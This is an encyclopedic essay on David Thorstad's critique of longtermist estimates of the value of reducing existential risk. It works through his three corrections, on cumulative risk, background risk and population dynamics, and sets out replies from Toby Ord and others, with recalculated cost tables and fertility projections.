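# David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" and the replies to it

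## The paper and the estimates it challenges

*Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad about the value of lowering the chance of human extinction. Several philosophers had estimated this value to be so high that ordinary ways of saving lives, such as protecting people from malaria, seem trivial by comparison. Thorstad argues that their estimates are too high, often by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He attributes this to three mistakes: measuring risk over the whole future instead of century by century, ignoring the risks that an intervention leaves in place, and assuming that people will fill whatever space could support them.

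The usual definition of existential risk, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. An existential catastrophe can therefore leave survivors, for instance if civilisation collapses and never recovers. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) accordingly treats extinction risk and existential risk as related but separate terms in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could cause extinction.

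The estimates matter because they affect how people should give their money and time. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong versions say it far outweighs helping people now. In a blog series on the paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad writes that if the high estimates are correct, longtermism is "(nearly) a foregone conclusion" on many philosophical views. Almost all altruistic spending should then go to preventing extinction.

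### The standard calculation

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A rescue attempt with a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives, the same as an attempt that is certain to save five.

To apply this to extinction, let N be the number of people who will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction, and let p be the probability of extinction. Count value in lives, and suppose that extinction leaves none. The expected number of future lives is then (1 − p)N. Now someone spends money that lowers the probability of extinction from p to p − d. The expected number of future lives rises to (1 − p + d)N, and the gain is the difference:

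(1 − p + d)N − (1 − p)N = dN

The standard calculation just multiplies the number of lives at stake, N, by the reduction in the probability of losing them, d. The original probability, p, has cancelled out, so the result seems not to depend on how dangerous the world was. Even a tiny d gives a large result if N is large enough.

Bostrom offered a deliberately cautious version in 2013. He assumed that one billion people live on Earth for another billion years and never settle space or create digital minds. That gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) then saves 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 (a hundred million) lives in expectation. Other writers assume far more future people. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives 10^52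 happy future people as an example. With that many, lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10^44 would also save a hundred million lives in expectation.

Dividing the cost of an action by dN gives a cost per life saved. In 2021, Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, philosophers who defend strong longtermism, estimated that efforts in the 1980s and 1990s to detect potentially lethal asteroids had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), the working-paper version of the article, compares this with a 2021 estimate from GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. By these estimates, asteroid detection saves about 36,000 times as many lives per dollar in expectation.

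The price is so low because N is so large. Suppose that 10^14 people are still to come, or ten billion per century for ten thousand centuries. A dollar that lowers the probability of extinction by seven in a hundred trillion then saves seven lives in expectation, at about fourteen cents each. (These inputs only illustrate the scale; they do not reproduce Greaves and MacAskill's derivation.) Nobody could observe a change in risk that small. The price depends on a model of the threat and an estimate of how many people will live in the future.

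Thorstad uses the asteroid figure in his introduction to show what is at stake, but he never recalculates it, so a reader who accepts all three of his corrections still has no revised figure for asteroid detection. He applies his own calculations to other estimates: Bostrom's, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 study of biosecurity spending, and several models of how many people will live on Earth or beyond it.

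### What Thorstad grants

Thorstad adopts a broadly totalist view of population, on which adding good lives makes the world better, no matter who lives them or when. He also takes a broadly consequentialist approach, judging actions that affect existential risk by their results. He explains that many people think these assumptions are the most charitable to defenders of existential risk work. Adopting them also keeps his argument separate from objections that reject them.

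He also models every existential catastrophe as extinction, partly because many of the estimates he reconstructs do the same and he wants to avoid being accused of "fiddling with modeling assumptions". Another reason is that, on many views, the world after a catastrophe with survivors would have comparatively little value, so counting it as zero may change little. His last reason is simplicity. Readers who dislike the restriction can apply his conclusions only to extinction and think differently about other existential risks. The paper doesn't estimate the value of preventing a permanent global tyranny, for example.

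Near the end of the paper, Thorstad briefly discusses the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He acknowledges that it is one way to keep the value of reducing risk high, but he had already written a separate paper on it and wanted this one to bring out three further sources of inflation. Setting the hypothesis mostly aside limits his conclusion more than any of his other ground rules, since the value of reducing risk could still be high if the hypothesis is true.

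Most philosophical critics of longtermism reject an assumption that Thorstad keeps. Some follow Jan Narveson in holding that creating happy people does not in itself make the world better, a position known as neutrality. N then includes only the people who will exist anyway. Richard Pettigrew draws on risk aversion, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Bradley Monton argues against letting very small probabilities of enormous payoffs dictate a choice. Other critics appeal to rights, to each person's freedom to favour their own projects, or to duties of repair that come before any duty to the far future.

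Thorstad thinks that many of these objections will have difficulty succeeding if their defenders accept the existing estimates. For a critic who values one life today as much as a hundred future ones, the fourteen cents becomes fourteen dollars, and asteroid detection still beats bed nets by more than 350 to one. But if better arithmetic had first raised the price to $500 per life, the same discount would make it $50,000, and bed nets would win easily. So a correction to the mathematics can be decisive even when the correction alone does not make extinction prevention the worse buy. Thorstad allows that neutrality may succeed without such a correction, even against astronomical numbers, because someone who gives no weight to additional lives can ignore how many there might be.

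The concessions also widen the audience for the argument. A committed total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare in the world as possible, can dismiss appeals to neutrality or rights because they rest on a different ethics. The three corrections are harder to dismiss, because Thorstad accepts the total utilitarian's ethics and disputes only the values of N and d. But this makes his argument depend on factual claims about risk and population many centuries ahead, where evidence is thin, and a critic can dispute those claims without discussing ethics.

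### From blog to journal

The argument appeared in stages. Thorstad posted the first part of the blog series on 27 May 2023, and Eevee and Thorstad (2023) followed with a link on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 July. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find the best ways to do good with limited resources; many longtermists belong to it.) That same month, the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford where Thorstad worked, issued the paper as Working Paper 7-2023, under the title *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. The journal *Ethics* published the final version, without "Three" in the title, online on 9 September 2024 and in print that October (volume 135, issue 1, pages 122 to 150).

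In the introduction to the working paper, Thorstad concludes that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk "will be far from astronomical" after the corrections. The draft he submitted to *Ethics* had the same wording. Thorstad later recounted on the forum that a referee found this too weak, because the referee thought only assumptions that make the value extremely small were worth considering. He therefore rewrote the sentence to say that, under many assumptions, short-termist interventions (those valued for their near-term benefits) will be more valuable than longtermist ones, even within models that leading effective altruists have proposed.

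The two claims differ considerably. An intervention that saves a life for $500 is ten times as cost-effective as bed nets but far from astronomically valuable. That outcome would fit the earlier sentence but contradict the later one. Thorstad added that he often tries to be more noncommittal than his published papers suggest, so the earlier wording may better reflect what he set out to show.

Thorstad also said in an interview that he had to rewrite some of the demographic section after people asked whether he was uncertain about demographic forecasts. The working paper already includes a warning that the projections could be wrong, so he may have done some of that rewriting before July 2023.

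### The dispute over the word "mistakes"

The title echoes "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about errors in moral reasoning. One was the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each person in a joint rescue with an equal share of the lives saved. Parfit imagined a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save together. One of the four could leave to save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to step in. On the share-of-the-total view, the rescuer who could leave does more good by staying, because a quarter of the miners is twenty-five people and leaving saves only ten. But if that rescuer leaves, all 110 people are saved, so the view counts wrongly even though none of the facts are in dispute.

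Toby Ord, in a comment on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that Thorstad had not found any mistakes in the moral mathematics. Ord is a philosopher whose book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), is cited by Thorstad. In his view, Thorstad accepts the moral mathematics, which is a large expected value calculation over everyone's wellbeing, and disputes three empirical assumptions about how risk and population will change over time. Ord did not think Thorstad had even shown errors in the modelling, only that the modellers had relied on assumptions they left in the background. He liked seeing those assumptions brought forward, but thought Thorstad's replacements were more misleading than the originals. He also found the title "a bit insulting to your peers". Philosophers usually write that an opponent assumed Q and that Q is not safe to assume,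 which keeps attention on Q. Thorstad thanked him for the comments and kept the word "mistakes" in the title.

Ord is right about the comparison with Parfit. Thorstad does not dispute that the gain is dN, and he writes that Bostrom's claim is "not strictly speaking false", only misleading. There is still some justification for the word "mistake". Thorstad complains that many of the most important parameters are "neither modeled nor discussed", and leaving a parameter out of a model amounts to choosing a value for it without giving a reason. That is poor practice even if the value later proves defensible. Whether it makes the final estimate wrong depends on the value.

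The working paper does contain a mathematical complaint in the stricter sense, in a footnote about the biosecurity study. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the number of biological catastrophes per century and the number of life-years that a catastrophe would cost, and then multiplied the two estimates. But riskier futures are also shorter ones. Suppose that two futures are equally likely, one with a threat level of 3 and a length of 1, the other with a threat level of 1 and a length of 3. The product is 3 in both cases. Someone who averages first and multiplies afterwards gets 2 × 2 = 4, which is too high. Ord wrote that this point intrigued him much more than the complaint about background risk and that he would have loved to see Thorstad develop it. (The footnote is itself slightly off: Thorstad says that the two methods agree only if the product never varies, when it is enough for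 the quantities to be independent.)

If the three main corrections identify errors of reasoning, the high estimates fall for everyone, whatever they expect of the next million years. If they identify doubtful assumptions, the estimates fall only as far as a reader shares Thorstad's doubts, and a longtermist can defend them by arguing that a long, safe and populous future is likely enough. Ord defended them this way in the same thread, beginning with Bostrom's billion years.

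## Cumulative risk and background risk

Bostrom assumes that humanity's next billion years could contain 10^16 lives, so reducing the risk of losing them all by 10^-8 would save 10^8 lives in expectation. Thorstad's first correction concerns which risk is being reduced.

Period risk, written r, is the probability of extinction within one century, given survival until then. Cumulative risk is the probability of extinction within N centuries. If r is the same in every century, humanity survives all N with probability (1 − r)^N, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Even a small period risk therefore produces a high cumulative risk over enough centuries. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, put the risk of extinction at 0.1% per year. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, humanity would then have about a 90% chance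 of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years.

A reduction in risk can also be relative or absolute. A relative cut of 20% lowers a 10% risk to 8%, while an absolute cut of 20 percentage points lowers a 30% risk to 10%. Bostrom must mean an absolute cut, because he multiplies it directly by the number of lives. He must also mean a cut in cumulative risk, since only that gives a 10^-8 chance of saving everyone who could live in the next billion years.

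### Ten million safe centuries

A billion years is ten million centuries. If someone lowers the cumulative risk by 10^-8, humanity must afterwards have at least a 10^-8 chance of surviving all of them. Thorstad asks how safe each century would have to be for that:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8, so r ≈ 1.8 × 10^-6

Even this tiny chance of lasting a billion years requires a constant risk of about two in a million per century. (Thorstad's working paper and blog post both give 1.6 in a million, which would make the survival chance about 10^-7, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%. Ord estimates one in six, and the median answer at a 2008 conference in Oxford was 19%. Risk would have to fall about a hundred-thousandfold from that level and stay there. Thorstad concludes that the reduction Bostrom describes as tiny is in a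 clear sense very large.

He also argues that cumulative risk is mostly outside our control. People alive now can make this century safer, and perhaps the next few, but they can probably do little about the risk a million centuries from now.

The calculation assumes that every century is equally dangerous. Dan Keys questioned this in a comment on the forum copy of the blog post, Eevee and Thorstad (2023), *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*. Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% then adds 10^-8 to the chance of surviving the whole period, without changing the risk in any later millennium.

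Thorstad replied that a constant rate is a reasonable average only if risk varies little between centuries. But he wanted a reason to expect risk to fall, since the usual account is that technology drives existential risk, and technology is advancing quickly. He wrote that "assignments of probability are not arguments", so putting a probability on a safe future doesn't provide that reason.

### Ord's reply

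Ord, commenting on Thorstad's working paper, accepted that lasting a billion years requires an average risk of roughly one in a billion per year, and doubted that Bostrom would disagree. (This is stricter than Thorstad's threshold of 18 in a billion per year because Ord has in mind a decent chance of lasting that long. At one in a billion, the chance is about 37%.) But he denied that anyone's intervention has to bring the risk down that far. Bostrom needs only some chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that risk will fall that low or lower, for whatever reason. An intervention that gets humanity through the present century then also gives it that chance of a very long future. Ord found one in a million eminently plausible, and his own best guess was much higher.

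He cited the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, as evidence that such low risks occur. Its family has survived for about 500 million years. No complex species has lasted a billion years, but complex life has not existed that long either. Ord agreed that period risk is often a useful check on an estimate, but he thought Bostrom's estimate passes it.

The nautilus is weaker evidence than it looks. Ord chose it because it survived, and a lineage with ten times the risk he mentions would still have about a 1 in 150 chance of lasting 500 million years. With enough lineages, some will last that long by luck. The nautilus also has no technology, so its survival is little evidence about the technological dangers that account for most of the 15 to 20%. Still, Ord only needs very low risk to be possible, and the example makes that possibility hard to dismiss outright.

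His main point is correct, and it defeats the suggestion that someone who wants Bostrom's 10^8 lives must personally make ten million centuries safe. But it's worth putting his one in a million back into the calculation. Take a cut of 10^-8 in *this century's* risk, and suppose that survivors have a one-in-a-million chance of the full billion years and otherwise die out fairly soon. The gain from the long future is

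10^-8 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 100 lives

which is close to the 80 lives that the same cut saves in expectation among the eight billion people alive today. To gain 10^8 lives, someone would have to cut this century's risk by a full percentage point, say from 20% to 19%. Nobody would call that "a mere one-millionth of one percentage point".

Part of the first correction therefore still holds. Bostrom's figure is right for a cut in cumulative risk, but the things people can do mostly reduce risk over the next few decades. Such a reduction lowers cumulative risk by nearly the same amount only if humanity, having survived this century, is very likely to survive the whole billion years. Otherwise the 10^8 must be multiplied by the probability of surviving that long, a factor Bostrom's sentence doesn't mention.

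### The biosecurity model

Thorstad's second correction concerns background risk, the risk of extinction from sources that an intervention does not address. Someone saved from a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. His main example is a cost estimate from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017).

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a World Bank estimate of the cost of bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards to calculate that a century of such protection would cost about $250 billion. The World Bank thought this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed it would cut extinction risk by only 1% in relative terms, since a pathogen capable of killing everyone would probably be designed to get past medical defences. They put 10^16 life-years at stake, based on a population of ten billion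 lasting about a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammalian species.

That leaves the probability of a biological extinction this century, which they estimated in three ways:

- An informal survey at the 2008 conference gave medians of 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one.
- A model of laboratory accidents and misuse took the chance of a pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity.
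- An extrapolation from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks gave the chance of an attack or war that kills more than five billion people, and assumed that a tenth of these would lead to extinction.

With the 2% figure, the spending saves 0.02 × 0.01 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^12 life-years, at 12.5 cents each. Across the three methods, the cost ranges from 12.5 cents to about $1,600 per life-year.

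Thorstad adds the other risks. Let b be the biological risk per century and n the non-biological risk, and assume that the two kinds of catastrophe never strike in the same century, so that r = b + n. Each century that humanity survives contains 10^12 life-years. The expected number of future life-years is therefore

10^12 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] ≈ 10^12 × (1/r − 1)

The sum should stop after 10,000 centuries, but at the risks considered here the terms after that add almost nothing. If r is 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more full centuries.

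Now suppose that the intervention lowers biological risk by 1% in every century, forever. Total risk falls from r to r − 0.01b, and the gain in life-years is

10^12 × [1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r] = 10^12 × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

If the intervention lowers biological risk in this century only, just the first step gets safer. The chance of surviving it rises by 0.01b, and whoever survives faces the old risk r from then on. Counting the century just survived, they can expect 1/r centuries, so the gain is

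10^12 × 0.01b / r

Dividing $250 billion by each gain gives the cost per life-year. The table shows the recomputed costs for the highest and lowest estimates from each method.

| Biological risk per century, b | Original estimate | r = 20%, cut in every century | r = 20%, cut this century only | r = 1%, cut in every century | r = 1%, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, high: 0.02 | $0.125 | $50 | $250 | $0.25 (b = 0.01) | $25 (b = 0.01) |
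| Survey, low: 0.0005 | $5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $5 | $500 |
| Laboratory model, high: 0.00008 | $31 | $12,500 | $62,500 | $31 | $3,125 |
| Laboratory model, low: 0.0000016 | $1,563 | $625,000 | $3.1 million | $1,563 | $156,250 |
| Extrapolation, high: 0.00014 | $18 | $7,100 | $36,000 | $18 | $1,800 |
| Extrapolation, low: 0.00005 | $50 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $50 | $5,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, a figure that ignores any long-term benefits of their work. Only one of the twelve estimates for cutting this century's risk is lower.

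Two of Thorstad's entries need correcting, and both corrections make biosecurity look less cost-effective. For a total risk (r) of 1% and a cut in risk this century, he gives a lowest cost of $13, which requires a biological risk (b) of 2%, more than the total. He states in a footnote that he capped b at 1%, and with that cap the lowest cost is $25. He also copied the survey's low estimate as 0.005, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005, so his highest costs for the survey are ten times too low. With both corrections, his range of $13 to $50 becomes $25 to $500.

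Some of the worst results, however, come from combining inconsistent estimates. The 2% for engineered pandemics and the 19% for all risks come from the same survey, and anyone who trusts it for the second number should presumably trust it for the first. A life-year then costs about $240. Biosecurity is still two or three times as expensive as bed nets, but it is cheap by the standards of rich countries' health services, which often pay up to $100,000 per life-year. The $3.1 million figure requires assuming both that the world is extremely dangerous and that engineered diseases contribute almost nothing to the danger.

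Millett and Snyder-Beattie had also published less favorable estimates themselves. For policymakers who care mainly about the near term, they repeated the calculation with future benefits discounted by 1% a year, which reduces the value of those benefits about as fast as a 63% risk of extinction per century would. With the discount, the cost per life-year was $770 to $30,000 using the survey and $110,000 to $9.7 million using the other methods. They acknowledged that ordinary healthcare would be the better purchase under those other methods. They didn't treat the discount as an allowance for other extinction risks, but their results already showed how much the low cost estimates depended on benefits in the distant future.

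### Whether the second mistake repeats the first

In his comments on Thorstad's paper, Ord could not see how the second mistake differed much from the first. The table supports him. At r = 1%, the costs for a cut in every century are almost identical to the original ones, and below 1% they would be lower. This is odd, because correcting inflated cost-effectiveness should raise the costs.

Thorstad reads the original model as a cut in biological risk across all time, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced protection for a single century. Their formula makes better sense as a cut in this century's risk, followed by 10,000 perfectly safe centuries. It should then be compared with the formula for a cut in this century's risk only, and the correction replaces 10,000 centuries with 1/r, where r is the risk per century. At r = 20%, that is five centuries, a 2,000-fold drop. At r = 1%, it is 100 centuries,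 a 100-fold drop.

The same replacement can be made in Bostrom's estimate. With a billion people per century and r = 20%, a cut of 10^-8 in this century's risk gains 10^-8 × 10^9 × 5 = 50 lives instead of 10^8. Both high estimates depend on a long and nearly safe future after this century, and later risk lowers them whether it is biological or not.

Background risk matters in a separate way when an intervention is permanent. Suppose that r is 20%, of which 2 percentage points are biological, and someone abolishes biological risk forever. Total risk falls to 18%, and the expected future grows from 4 centuries to about 4.6. Even complete and lasting success against one threat achieves little if the others stay as they are. This is a useful warning to anyone who works on a single risk, but it doesn't explain the results for interventions that reduce risk only in this century.

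Ord also defended the assumption that humanity will last a million years. He agreed that if risk stays high, the value of reducing it drops from "overwhelming" to just "large", but he thought assuming that risk will stay high was more contentious than assuming humanity will last as long as a typical species. Another reader asked why, and called this the main point of disagreement. Part of Ord's case is that uncertainty about later risk tends to raise the expected length of the future. For example, a 1-in-400 chance of lasting 500 million years, as long as the nautilus, by itself adds 1.25 million years to the expected length, which is more than the million years in the cost table. How far such small chances can support the argument is a question for the debate over the time of perils.

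The error that intrigued Ord more, multiplying separate averages for risk and for the length of the future, can be very large in the biosecurity model. In an example with two equally likely worlds, the first has a biological risk of 2% per century and a total risk of 20%, so surviving this century is worth five centuries. In the second, biological risk is 0.01% per century and is the only risk, so surviving is worth 10,000 centuries. Averaging the biological risks and the lengths separately, then multiplying, gives a cost of about 50 cents per life-year. Calculating the gain in each world before averaging gives about $45, some ninety times as much.

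Unlike the two main corrections, this one applies to people who are quite optimistic about the future, since it doesn't require them to change any of their probabilities. Its limits are that the answer is still below Thorstad's $100 and that about nine-tenths of the value comes from the safe world.

### Keeping the risk low

A long future requires low risk in every century, so each generation depends on all the later ones. Thorstad calls this an intergenerational coordination problem. If the aim is a risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

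Thorstad gives several reasons why generations might not cooperate to keep existential risk very low. Getting risk that low may require real sacrifices, if it is possible at all, and each generation would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from extinction. People are impatient and only moderately altruistic, and they can't punish their descendants for being careless. He also asks which ways of binding later generations would be ethical, since those generations have no direct say in the agreement.

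Ord thought this part of the paper was very good, and wrote that many people who promote work on existential risk neglect the importance of lowering risk and then keeping it low. In *The Precipice* he suggests a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to stay within a diminishing share of a finite risk budget. The forum post *what is existential security* reproduces his numerical example. At a steady 1% risk per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the risks add up to about 10%, and humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

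Ord thinks a steady decline in risk may take less effort than it seems, because some work, such as building institutions to manage existential risk, lowers risk in many centuries at once. The supply of new dangerous technologies may also run out.

If he is right about such institutions, the formula for a cut that lasts only this century underestimates their value. A 1% cut in biological risk that lasts forever is worth about 1/r times as much as one that lasts a century, which is five times as much at r = 20% and a hundred times as much at r = 1%. But a constitution would have that effect only if people kept obeying it, and the generations it was meant to restrain would be the ones enforcing it.

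## Population dynamics

The number of future lives depends on how long humanity lasts and how many people live in each century. A region's carrying capacity is the largest population it could support. Population dynamics, the changes in population size through births, deaths and migration, determine how close a population comes to that limit. In his third correction, Thorstad argues that longtermists have treated carrying capacity as a forecast of population size.

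Their method is to multiply the number of people a region could hold per century by the number of centuries. Bostrom's billion people and ten million centuries give 10^16 lives. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), draws future people as stick figures that stand for ten billion lives each. He fills five pages with them and explains that a complete drawing would need five million figures on 20,000 pages. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates run from 10^14 lives on Earth to 10^36 in the Milky Way. Thorstad recalculated all of these with a constant extinction risk, using the formula for background risk:

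| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Original estimate | Expected lives, r = 20% | Expected lives, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10^10 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 |
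| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 |

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more full centuries, so every estimate drops to four times the carrying capacity. The result is small for Earth but still enormous for the Milky Way, so the population size also needs scrutiny. The Milky Way estimate of 4 × 10^25 is unrealistic because it assumes that people fill the galaxy from the start, when even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. Thorstad spreads the population evenly over time for simplicity and points out that this can only help the longtermist's case.

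### Fertility below replacement

For most of history, carrying capacity predicted population fairly well. When food was plentiful, people had more children until incomes fell back towards subsistence, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798. Industrialisation ended this pattern. The world could now feed far more than eight billion people, but many have chosen smaller families as women's opportunities, religious belief and ideas about family life have changed. Global fertility fell from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 in the figures Thorstad used.

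A population needs about 2.05 children per woman to replace itself, because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few children die young. Thorstad relied on projections from 2022 and earlier, in which growth ends by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion people. Newer projections are lower. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In its central projection, the population reaches about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100 (United Nations, 2024). A paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak much sooner, in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

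In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) asked how many people would ever live if low fertility lasted. Their model follows the people born each year as they age, have children and die. They use the UN's central projection until 2100, then assume that every country moves over a few decades to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. Fewer than 30 billion births would then remain, compared with about 120 billion so far. This would reduce the five million stick figures that MacAskill uses to represent future people to three.

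The total is small because each generation is only 1.66/2.05, or 81%, as large as the one before. At the 2022 rate of 140 million births a year, a thirty-year generation has about 4.2 billion members. If every later generation is 81% as large as the last, the sum is 4.2/(1 − 0.81), or about 22 billion. The full model gives more because fertility doesn't fall to 1.66 until after 2100. The exact rate hardly matters, since two or three stick figures remain with long-run fertility anywhere from 1.0 to 1.8.

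Geruso and Spears's best evidence that fertility will stay low comes from 27 countries with good records in which women's average lifetime number of children has fallen below 1.9. It has not since risen above two in any of them. They also cite a forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. But the 27 countries have had low fertility for only a few generations, and many of the same changes affected all of them, so they are not 27 independent tests. Demographers have forecast well over a few decades largely because most of the parents involved had already been born, an advantage they don't have when forecasting over centuries.

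In one recent set of projections, uncertainty about the world's population grows quickly after 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the Austrian research institute IIASA, describes scenarios by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and 4.2 billion people are alive in 2300. The other scenarios range from about one billion to more than 15 billion people in that year. The highest figure is sixteen times the lowest in 2300, compared with 1.6 times in 2100.

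Geruso and Spears acknowledge that there is "something silly about following the projection down forever". They use the projection to argue that a smaller population would be more vulnerable, and their published chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), describes depopulation as "a risk, not a certainty". Thorstad uses the same projection to argue that extinction would cost fewer lives, an argument that requires the decline to be permanent. In their model, annual births fall to 20 million around 2345 and 10 million around 2445. If births keep halving each century, fewer than three billion come after 2345. If fertility instead recovered in 2345, almost all of the projection would have been right, and the future could still hold trillions of people.

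The third correction also overlaps with the second. At a risk of 20% per century, MacAskill's estimate has already fallen to 40 billion lives, so lowering it to 30 billion changes little. At a risk of 1%, it falls from a trillion to 30 billion. Low fertility therefore changes the estimate most for people who expect a long and fairly safe future.

### Whether fertility will recover

High-fertility groups could reverse the decline by making up a growing share of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, that children often abandon their parents' norms, and that the groups would need many centuries to become a large share. Geruso and Spears add that the average in high-fertility groups has fallen from six children to 2.5. They cite a simulation in which a consistently high-fertility minority takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the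 world's population.

These are good reasons to expect little change by 2300. But suppose that a group of one million people averages three children per woman and keeps all of them as members. Each generation is 46% larger than the last, and the group passes ten billion in a little over 700 years, which is short compared with a million years. If 30% of the children leave in each generation, growth nearly stops, and reaching ten billion takes about 11,000 years. The objection requires only that one group, at some point in the future, have high fertility and keep enough of its children. Thorstad replies that norms have ample time to change over many centuries, but this is equally true of the norm of having small families.

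A writer in the forum thread *How do longtermists respond to "With a Whimper"* similarly objects that Geruso and Spears project a recent phenomenon forward for many times longer than it has lasted. The writer also expects housing and land, which now limit family size, to become much cheaper as the population shrinks. Geruso and Spears deny that any known force pulls fertility back to two children per woman. Cheaper housing might raise fertility somewhat, but fertility has fallen under very different economic conditions, so it is hard to rely on a change in any single cost to reverse the decline.

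Technology might also increase fertility by making children easier to raise. Thorstad replies that fertility has kept falling despite washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment, economic growth and much shorter working hours. This is evidence that modest improvements won't increase fertility. It is weaker evidence about artificial wombs or machines that could do most of the childcare, because those would change what parents have to do far more than washing machines did.

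In his comments on Thorstad's paper, Ord defended carrying capacity as "a simple defensible rough model" of population. He doubted that it is a good proxy in many situations, but thought it probably better than extrapolating current trends for millions of years. In his view, the separate estimates for Earth, the solar system and the galaxy already show how much the answer depends on scale. He agreed that longtermists should add cases of permanent population collapse, but expected them to change the average very little, since an even chance of collapse, for example, only halves the estimate.

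Thorstad argues, as a fallback, that even if fertility recovers, the population need not come anywhere near carrying capacity. It could settle at a hundredth of what its territory would support. This is plausible, but it supports a much smaller correction than Geruso and Spears's projection does. At that level, the galactic estimate would fall from 10^36 lives to 10^34.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

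Demography also affects how extinction compares with smaller disasters. Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only extinction prevents all later generations. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept his ethics but question whether the survivors would rebuild the population. Their chapter and Geruso and Spears's both appear in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

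Alexandrie and Eden divide the share of all future lives lost in a disaster by the share of current lives lost. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If the population recovers after a smaller disaster, its ratio is below 1. They assume that governments already divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each threat saves the same number of current lives. Under that assumption, a longtermist donor should favour the threats with the highest ratios.

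They work through three economic models of fertility:

- If social norms fix family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1.
- If natural resources limit the population, as Malthus thought, survivors have more resources each, raise larger families and refill the world. The ratio is below 1, but a permanent increase in resources would then raise the population permanently.
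- If parents weigh the cost of children against their own income, labour shortages raise wages and make time spent on children more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one when a disaster kills more than about 13% of people.

Their most general case is a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half of everything people use to produce goods. Each survivor has the same wage and wealth as before, and so the same economic reasons to have children, so the population stays at half the size it would have reached without the war.

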